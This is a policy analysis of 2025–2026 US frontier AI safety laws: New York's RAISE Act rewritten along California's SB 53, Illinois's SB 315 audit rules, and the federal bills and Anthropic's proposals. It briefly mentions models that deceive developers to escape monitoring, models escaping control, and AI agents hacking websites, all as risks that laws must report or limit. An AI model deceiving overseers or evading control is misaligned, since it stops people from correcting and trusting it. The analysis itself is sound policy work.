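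The governor's version removed the release ban and the clause on distillation, and used revenue instead of spending to determine which companies were covered. It lengthened the normal reporting deadline to 15 days and cut the maximum fine to $1 million. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* cites two anonymous sources who had seen this version. One said the message to legislators was "Take it or leave it." One of the sources also saw little difference between signing it and vetoing the bill, because the largest developers already had to do the same things in California. Signing it would mainly allow New York's attorney general to punish them too.

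The legislators at first refused Hochul's proposal. Gounardes wrote on X, "I know which side I'm fighting on," according to Fox News. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes a stalemate in which the governor treated her proposal as a best offer. By 19 December they had a deal. Hochul accepted the 72-hour deadline, a higher fine for repeated violations and a new office to enforce the law. She also agreed to require developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, whereas her draft had required them only to describe how they "approach" them. The legislators gave up the release ban and the spending threshold.

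Hochul signed the original bill that day on the understanding that the legislature would replace it the following year (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). The legislators' announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), described the agreed terms as if they were already in the law, saying the act "increases fines to $3 million dollars for repeat violations". That maximum was higher than California's but 90 percent lower than the one in the bill they had passed.

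Gounardes and Bores introduced the replacement on 8 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it. Going by these dates, its release ban was in force for about a week.

### Why the governor wanted California's text

Hochul's official reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the signing memo that Davis Wright Tremaine quotes. The release ban was vague, because it depended on what an attorney general or a court considered an "unreasonable" risk. But she could have asked the legislators to define the term. SB 53 has no release ban, so it avoids the problem.

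AI companies and start-ups had also urged Hochul to bring the act closer to SB 53, according to Axios. So had Tech:NYC, a trade group for the city's technology companies, according to Dayen in The American Prospect. Lapowsky's sources partly disagree. They say that Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording and that Hochul went further than the group asked. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) praised her for aligning the act "largely with California's AI law". There is good evidence that the industry wanted the two laws aligned, but weaker evidence that any one group persuaded Hochul to replace the whole text.

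Both sides had raised money for Governor Hochul, so donations are a poor explanation of why she chose one of them. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser in October that brought in nearly $250,000, and the investor Ron Conway and Tech:NYC's president helped her raise money in San Francisco. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed, calling it a "gut reaction", that she was frightened by Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president. The fund was attacking Bores during his campaign for Congress, which ended in defeat in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

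### Three texts compared

The table compares the RAISE Act as passed, California's SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended. The amended terms come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The SB 53 terms mostly follow the comparison in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a client note from the law firm Cooley.

| Subject | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
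|---|---|---|---|
| Release ban | Yes, for models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No | No |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Stolen model weights | Reportable if the theft shows an increased risk | Reportable if someone is hurt | Reportable if someone is hurt |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
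| Who receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Outside audits | No | No | No |
| Special whistleblower protection | No | Yes | No |
| Threshold for the main duties | $100 million spent on computing | $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue |

The audits were gone from the bill by 9 June, so Hochul did not remove them. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* wrongly lists them among the requirements of the bill that passed, and Cooley wrongly says that the amendments removed them. Both seem to have relied on the March 2025 text. Cooley also gives that version's definition of a large developer, including a $5 million minimum that the legislature had since dropped. Under the amended law, a developer must describe how it uses outside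 evaluators and disclose how involved they were with each new model, but nobody has to check whether it follows its own plan.

The sources also disagree about how much of the original act survived. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". The San Francisco Public Press called it nearly indistinguishable from California's in effect, and found that the borrowed provisions were about a 95 percent match for SB 53. The Public Press is right about what companies must do to prevent a catastrophe. Like SB 53, the amended law lets developers set their own standards in their safety frameworks. New York can fine a developer for breaking a promise to hold back dangerous models, but the developer can leave that promise out of its framework, or change the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days.

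Gounardes has a better case on enforcement. New York's new office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, while the agency that administers SB 53 has no similar general power. Large developers must register with the office every two years, name their main owners and pay its costs. The bill that legislators passed did not include such an office, so the amended law goes further on this point. But the office's power is limited to carrying out the law and probably would not let it restore the release ban. The New York Law Journal (2025) also noted that the office's authority was narrower than the bill's sponsors had hoped.

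The 72-hour deadline matters less than it appears to, because the amended law narrows what companies must report. Most incidents now count only if they cause injury, death or very large damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, when this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Lapowsky and the Public Press therefore overstate the change slightly when they describe it as reporting only after harm. Field's report that Hochul lengthened the deadline is true of her first proposal but not of the final text.

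Replacing the text also made New York's law stricter in a few places. The casualty threshold fell from at least 100 people to more than 50, and large developers must now send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But New York's whistleblower protections are weaker than California's, because legislators removed their own from the bill before it passed and the final deal did not include California's.

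### How one state's compromise became another's first draft

The rule on stolen weights is the clearest example of a concession spreading from California to New York. California's legislators narrowed the rule in September 2025. Gounardes considered this a loophole, and had written New York's bill to require a report before anyone was hurt. His spokesman told the Public Press that a theft was "enough of a red flag" to deserve one. Hochul's office insisted on California's approach, and Gounardes said, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that." The change to the definition of an incident took up only 12 lines of California's text, and it could reach New York's law with the rest of SB 53 without any company there asking for it.

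Because the negotiations started from SB 53 rather than the bill that had passed, legislators also had to argue for restoring provisions such as the release ban, when Hochul would otherwise have had to argue for deleting them. They had only days left, and the alternative was a veto. One of Lapowsky's sources said SB 53 was "always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling. Bores replied after the deal that the additions proved it was not the ceiling. The deadline and the new office do go beyond SB 53, but the safety duties do not.

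Copying California's text lets companies use much of the same paperwork in both states and gives legislators an answer to the complaint that every state is writing different rules. Bores had talked to policymakers in other states about standardising their bills, according to Bellan. That answer was especially useful in December 2025, when President Trump was about to sign an executive order against state AI laws. But SB 53 was the result of a bargain with California's governor and companies. Copying it meant accepting concessions that New York's legislators had not made and that California's legislators have never fully explained.

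On 8 January 2026, the day Gounardes and Bores introduced the replacement text, Governor Newsom called SB 53 "a template for the nation" and said New York had "adopted our approach".

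## How did outside audits return in Illinois after California dropped them?

In early 2026, Anthropic supported an Illinois bill that included outside audits. Legislators kept the audits when they moved to a milder bill, SB 315, in May. OpenAI had been backing a rival bill that limited developers' liability, but it endorsed SB 315 too. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year, mainly to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The companies may have agreed because the politics had changed, or because these audits cost them little.

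### What Illinois copied

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes most of its text from California's SB 53, including the definitions, the list of topics for a safety framework, and the narrow whistleblower protection. It follows New York in setting a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, capping penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and requiring large developers to register and pay the cost of administering the law.

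Illinois also copied California's concession on reporting stolen model weights, which is now law in three states.

### What an auditor must check

The audit covers one section of the law, on safety frameworks and public statements. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework on the required topics, follows it and reviews it every year. The auditor also checks whether the developer publishes a report with each new model, sends summaries of the risks from models in internal use to the state, and avoids materially false statements about risk.

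The audit does not cover incident reports or whistleblower protection, because they are in other sections of the act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the audit's scope by describing an audit of the developer's obligations under the whole act. Crowell & Moring go further and describe an examination of "model risks and mitigations", but the auditor does not have to test a model or judge whether its safeguards are good enough. For example, if a framework promises that two outside teams will test each new model for help with biological weapons, the auditor has to confirm that two teams did so. The company passes even if their tests were too easy to reveal anything.

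The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which calls for more judgment. This includes assessing whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out.

Under SB 315, the developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which can't depend on the findings. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, but no agency approves the developer's choice. Since a developer can hire a different firm the next year, an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to be lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) warns of conflicts of interest when companies commission and pay for their own evaluations. California's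 SB 1047 would have let the state fine auditors who knowingly misreported their findings, but SB 315 has no such penalty.

The auditor can see any material reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer may require the auditor to read it on site and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may make the same redactions, so they may never see the full version.

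### The rival bills

OpenAI began the session by supporting a very different bill, SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced on 4 February 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). Under it, a developer would not have been liable if its model killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or caused more than $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer had acted intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that the developer would have had to publish a safety plan, but that the bill contained no means of enforcing this.

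Anthropic came out against SB 3444 in April, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". In 2024 the company had wanted SB 1047 to rely mainly on liability after a catastrophe, and SB 3444 would have removed most of that liability. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that the bill gave developers near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which required a public safety and child protection plan and made developers liable if their models seriously harmed a child. In the House, Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* proposed requiring a similar plan and outside audits of large frontier developers. Anthropic supported this bill too, so it had accepted an audit requirement before SB 315 took shape.

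### How SB 315 replaced them

Senators heard nearly four dozen AI bills at two long hearings in April and negotiated privately with companies. Moore (2026) reports in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* that Anthropic and OpenAI took part and had both hired lobbyists in Springfield. Senator Mary Edly-Allen had sponsored a Senate version of Didech's bill but gave it up for SB 315, which had no child protection rules. She attributed the switch to "recommendations and red lines" that came up in the talks, but Moore does not report whose they were.

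Edly-Allen kept the audits because she wanted "outside reporting rather than reporting from within". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocate who helped shape the bill, testified that three leading developers had found their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon.

She filed the new text on 11 May. By 14 May, OpenAI had issued a statement of support and Anthropic's lobbyist had told a Senate committee that his company supported the bill. Anthropic says it was the first AI lab to support it, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The statements came so close together that their order matters less than how much each company had changed its position, and OpenAI had changed its position much more.

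The following week, senators amended the audit rules. The table compares the first draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), with the version the Senate passed.

| Subject | Draft of 11 May | Version the Senate passed |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None stated | Demonstrated competence; no financial interest in the developer |
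| Contents of the report | Any breaches the auditor identifies | Whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material deviations |
| Redactions in the state's copy | Only those that federal law requires | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security as well |
| Complying through an equivalent federal law | Incident reporting only | The whole act, if the federal law also requires equivalent audits |

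Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, attributes the requests to the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, but does not say who asked for what. The Republican leader, John Curran, had complained that nothing in the draft would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor, and the new qualifications for auditors address that complaint. Anthropic is the only developer on the list and had an obvious interest in the wider redactions, but no public letter shows that it asked for them.

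The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on 21 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The House passed it 110–0 six days later, Capitol News Illinois reported.

### Can anyone do these audits?

TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, told senators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. NetChoice (2026) also objected that SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" when nobody has written such standards for frontier model safety and nobody certifies the auditors. It argued that developers could be fined for not buying audits that nobody can yet provide. NetChoice asked the House to delete the audits or at least study their feasibility first. In the same letter, it objected to a ban on releasing models that posed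 an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to a definition of risks to children, but neither was in the text the Senate had passed five days earlier.

Didech said that legislators had researched the market and found small specialist firms and international accounting firms that could do the audits. Wisor told WIRED that developers might use Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC, or research organisations such as METR and Transluce. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, adds that the 2028 start leaves time to develop methods, and that an auditor can check whether a company kept its promises even if there is no agreed standard for a safe model.

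That is a good answer to the claim that the audits are impossible, but only if the promises are clear. The NYU centre quotes one developer's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input", which the developer would satisfy even if it never consulted anyone. A company with a precise framework is therefore more likely to get an unfavourable audit than one with a vague framework, and SB 315 does little to correct this.

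Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which had also fought New York's RAISE Act, objected that start-ups with no lawyers on staff could not afford audits. The audits apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Kudon replied that $500 million would not be much money as the industry grew, but a company with that much revenue can pay for a lawyer.

### Why did the developers agree?

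Alex Bores says the industry had refused audits in New York's RAISE Act a year earlier. One explanation for the change is outside pressure and new circumstances. OpenAI drew heavy criticism for supporting SB 3444 in April and endorsed SB 315 within a month. Its chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has since told WIRED that the company's blanket support for SB 3444 was an oversight and that it never supported the liability shield. His account is hard to accept because the shield was the bill's central provision and an OpenAI spokesperson had defended the bill's approach in April.

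OpenAI also had a new reason to want more state laws. With no federal law in place, it hoped that states would copy one another until they had created a national standard. Lehane (2026) calls this strategy "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Illinois legislators estimated that their state, California and New York together made up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty. California and New York already imposed most of the same duties on OpenAI, so a similar law in Illinois would add few new ones and might discourage other states from writing stricter laws.

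The audit's light demands on developers do not explain why both companies endorsed the bill. A developer writes the plan, picks the auditor and redacts the report, but the audits that California dropped in 2025 would have demanded about as little, since developers would have hired their own auditors there too. The softer wording of late May can't explain the endorsements either, unless senators had privately promised the companies those changes, because both had already endorsed the stricter draft.

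Low cost better explains the contrast with New York. If the RAISE Act had kept its audits, an auditor might have had to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release under the bill's ban, instead of only checking whether a company had kept its own promises.

The companies' private comments on audits in 2025 would help show which of the two explanations is right. If they opposed a clause like Illinois's that year and accepted one in 2026, a change in cost can't be the reason. But neither company is publicly known to have asked California to drop its audit requirement, so Anthropic in particular may never have changed its mind.

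A second test is how the two companies respond to a more demanding audit, in which outsiders judge whether a model is safe to release. Wisor wants such audits to be the next step. Lehane calls independent audits a core element of state laws, but warns states against "policy creep" and wants federal experts to do the technical reviews. In September 2026 both companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside their labs with access similar to an employee's, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The promise goes well beyond what Illinois requires, but it is voluntary and the companies largely control the terms.

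The frameworks will provide more evidence, because developers must publish them and explain any material changes. Anyone will be able to see whether developers replace firm promises with vague ones before the first audits in 2028. For now, changed circumstances better explain why OpenAI moved when it did, while the audits' low cost helps explain why neither company fought them.

### California's rules for auditors

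California returned to outside audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills about auditors. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote one of them, SB 813, and Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored it, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to hire one.

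Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that the law carries out a main recommendation of Newsom's expert panel, but the panel mainly had independent researchers in mind.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote the other bill, AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their work. It had a hearing two weeks before her own committee added a requirement to SB 53 that developers hire auditors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). OpenAI supported both bills, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

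Other states are exploring similar ideas. Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five verification organisations, and Virginia is studying whether such organisations would be useful. Under two federal proposals, licensed bodies would assess frontier models.

California's standards could address part of TechNet's objection, since a developer could choose a designated or registered auditor for its Illinois audit. But Illinois does not require developers to do this, and its audits begin a year before California's 2029 deadline for auditors to register.

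## Who is writing the federal bills?

Members of Congress and Anthropic wrote the main federal proposals of 2026. The nonprofits that had sponsored California's bills mostly responded to other people's drafts. Their clearest success in Washington came in 2025, when they helped stop Congress from barring state AI laws. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed any frontier AI safety bill.

### The attempts to bar state laws

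In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes, so this was the easiest route for a measure that Democrats opposed. But everything in such a bill has to affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money.

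More than 100 organisations, including advocacy groups and university centres, signed an open letter against the ban, and Encode lobbied against it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors, who had more influence over Republicans, also objected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in the New York Times. He recalled this in a later essay, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

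Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version of the ban and then withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates opposition to it, since even Cruz voted for removal after his deal with Blackburn collapsed. Blackburn was mainly worried about children and about musicians whose voices AI could copy. The frontier safety groups helped as part of a broad coalition, but they probably would not have won by talking only about catastrophes.

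Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instead. He created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with those laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump also told his advisers to prepare a bill for Congress that would override state rules.

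Anyone who wanted preemption now had to offer something in return. Most 2026 proposals combine federal duties for developers with some limit on state laws.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first large bipartisan proposal on 4 June 2026, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, covered jobs and cybersecurity as well as frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

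Its safety rules closely resembled the state laws. They used the same revenue threshold for the duty to publish a safety framework and the same casualty and damage figures for a catastrophic risk. The penalties were much larger than California's, at up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

The draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would enforce the federal version. Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. Either way, a state legislature could not have tightened its own rules until the three years were up.

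The line between development and deployment is also hard to draw. A ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York dropped in 2025, restricts deployment but would change how companies develop their models. Companies could argue in court that such a law was preempted, and states could dispute this.

Safety groups attacked the preemption clause at once. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it turned the floor set by the states into a federal ceiling. His group was already running advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control, but argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Trahan's office had argued in a document accompanying the draft that the federal government should handle transparency,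 audits and whistleblower protection because it could do so better.

On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with five original cosponsors, including Trahan. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure that Obernolte and his colleagues took from the June draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties as model cards (public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with more demanding rules for larger developers. Despite the groups' campaign in June, its sponsors still promised uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state rules.

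Nonprofits nevertheless indirectly shaped some of the bill's contents. The framework and the definition of catastrophe came from the state laws, which California's sponsors had helped write. The federal bill could also include the concessions made in those laws.

### The Senate talks

The Senate's most important negotiations involved Cruz, the majority leader John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The three senators published no text. Most of what is known comes from anonymous Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks, who spoke to Reuters. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises their account.

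The senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The duty would bring back something close to the "reasonable care" rule in SB 1047, which none of the three state laws contains.

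Under the terms Stan describes, the government could also block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws. The senators had not settled how strong the power to block releases should be or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

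On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute in the talks over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the November election, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

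### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938 in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for the most powerful models. Developers would have to take part and give the department information such as code and model weights on request. They could not deploy a model without taking part, and a company that broke this rule would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

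The bill would require developers to take part in testing, but a developer whose model did badly could still release it, at least until Congress adopted the permanent rules that the department would have to propose. Still, the bill relies less than the other three proposals on a company's own account of its safety, because government staff would do the testing.

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote. Groups of AI agents had recently hacked public websites, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly voiced fears about their own products. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes the senators as writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the election and warned against smothering innovation.

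### Anthropic's own draft

Developers were also writing federal proposals, and OpenAI published one in early summer 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified preemption far more fully than the testing methods, risk thresholds and assessors its plan depended on. If Congress adopted such a plan, the state laws could disappear well before a working federal system replaced them.

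Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's document. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers publish safety frameworks and regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. It also called for "surgical" preemption, so that states could still regulate matters such as child safety. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a further condition, that Congress should override state law only if the federal rules are at least as strict.

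The company then turned the framework into a bill and showed it privately to members of Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. The draft would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control.

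The table compares the four proposals. For the FRONTIER Act it uses some terms from the June draft, which may have changed.

| Proposal | Who sets safety standards | Who audits or tests | When government may block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, in frameworks that federal law requires | Independent auditors | Unclear; fines of up to $1 million a day in the June draft | Uniform national standards; June draft overrode laws on AI development for three years |
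| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks | Congress, through a duty of care | Not agreed | When officials judge it unsafe; the developer may go to court | Overridden |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy proposes permanent rules to Congress | Department of Energy | When the developer has not taken part in testing | No preemption clause |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers, in their own safety frameworks | Evaluators hired by the developer, with no licence | When it shows a court that catastrophe is an imminent risk | Some overridden; Anthropic has promised new wording |

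### Weaker or stronger than the FRONTIER Act?

The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, evidently the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after showing in court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk.

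Without a licensing rule, no agency could disqualify a lenient evaluator that a developer had chosen. Illinois's audit law has the same weakness.

The court rule would affect whether a model can be released while the company and the government argue. Under the Senate negotiators' plan, the government could stop a release and the company would have to sue, while under Anthropic's, the company could release the model unless the government persuaded a judge first. The word "imminent" would make a judge harder to persuade. If tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but nobody knew of a person planning to do so, a judge might well decide that the risk was serious but not imminent. Anthropic asked for a similar limit in SB 1047 in 2024.

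In other respects Anthropic's draft was tougher or gave states more room. It defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act placed its main duties only on developers with high revenue, so a small company with a powerful model could escape those duties but might fall under Anthropic's bill.

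Anthropic also wanted to preempt less state law than the June draft would have. Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which has little to do with catastrophic risk. Anthropic wanted states to stay free to regulate everything outside the specific safety functions in the federal law. However, the June draft's preemption would have expired after three years.

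Anthropic told Bloomberg that the bill represented the proposals in its framework, which it had publicly argued for. That fairly describes the general plan, but The Next Web reported that the company also admitted the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. An unclear preemption clause is a serious flaw because companies could use it to challenge state laws that Anthropic says it wants to keep.

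### What the nonprofits wanted

On 16 September, a month before the leak, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter. Its signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project, three of the groups that had sponsored California's bills. Consumer and family groups also signed, as did Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and signed as an individual. None of the five individuals gave a university affiliation, and the professors who had defended SB 1047 did not sign.

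The signatories set out three minimum conditions for a federal law:

- the government, not the companies, sets binding and enforceable safety standards;
- independent audits of advanced models are mandatory;
- federal rules are a floor, and states may go further.

The first condition is the most ambitious, because the three state laws let developers set their own standards. Encode and the Secure AI Project supported that approach in 2025, but a year later they were asking Congress for much more. They argued that companies had not been fully open about models escaping control, and that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose.

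No proposal in the table clearly met all three conditions. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill came closest on testing and left state laws alone, but it put off the question of permanent standards. The deal under discussion in the Senate would have given the government more power over releases in exchange for overriding state laws. The FRONTIER Act included the independent audits, but its June draft let each company choose the thresholds for judging its own risks.

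The third condition has a real drawback, since companies could face one federal law and many stricter state ones, and a badly written state law could affect developers everywhere. But a strong federal minimum would already cover much of what states now legislate on, so they would have less reason to add rules. If Congress passed a weak law and barred states from passing stricter ones, the public would have less protection than before, which is what the signatories feared.

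### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei moved closer to the nonprofits' position. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offered an "early outline" of federal legislation, not a finished bill. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes its five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
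2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an "unacceptable risk to the public".
3. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. For example, a company might have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
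5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second principle addresses both complaints about the October draft. Evaluators from outside government would need a licence, and officials could act on an "unacceptable" risk without showing that it was imminent. The new standard resembles the ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable risk", which Governor Hochul removed from New York's bill. Amodei still wanted a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary and secretive decisions. His concern is reasonable, since officials could use this power to destroy a company's main product, but the process could also delay action in an emergency.

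Amodei also took the nonprofits' side on state law. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He added that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The words "primarily" and "most areas" leave room for some preemption. Mowshowitz agreed with both points but would allow only the narrowest preemption, of things the federal law already regulates.

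Amodei's change of position fits a timeline he gave in August 2024, when he told Governor Newsom that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. He proposed some two years and three months later. The coalition's letter and the reaction to the leaked draft aren't needed to explain that timing. They are more likely to have influenced the details, such as licensing, though he does not credit them.

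Anthropic also voluntarily delayed training its next model from November to January and began waiting 14 days before letting a new model do research on improving later ones. Amodei proposed legislation requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). A company that waited that long alone could fall behind its rivals. Amodei also argued that voluntary measures are not enough because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others were safe.

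### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI, which cited an Axios column. Regulatory capture happens when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit, often by making it harder for smaller companies to compete. The column, VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day.

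Sacks had made a more specific objection to the leaked draft in October. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the 10^25 threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups. He had a point that a fixed threshold would cover more companies over time, because computing gets cheaper every year, and start-ups can afford lawyers and evaluators far less easily than Anthropic can. Congress could fix this by adding a revenue test or letting an agency raise the threshold.

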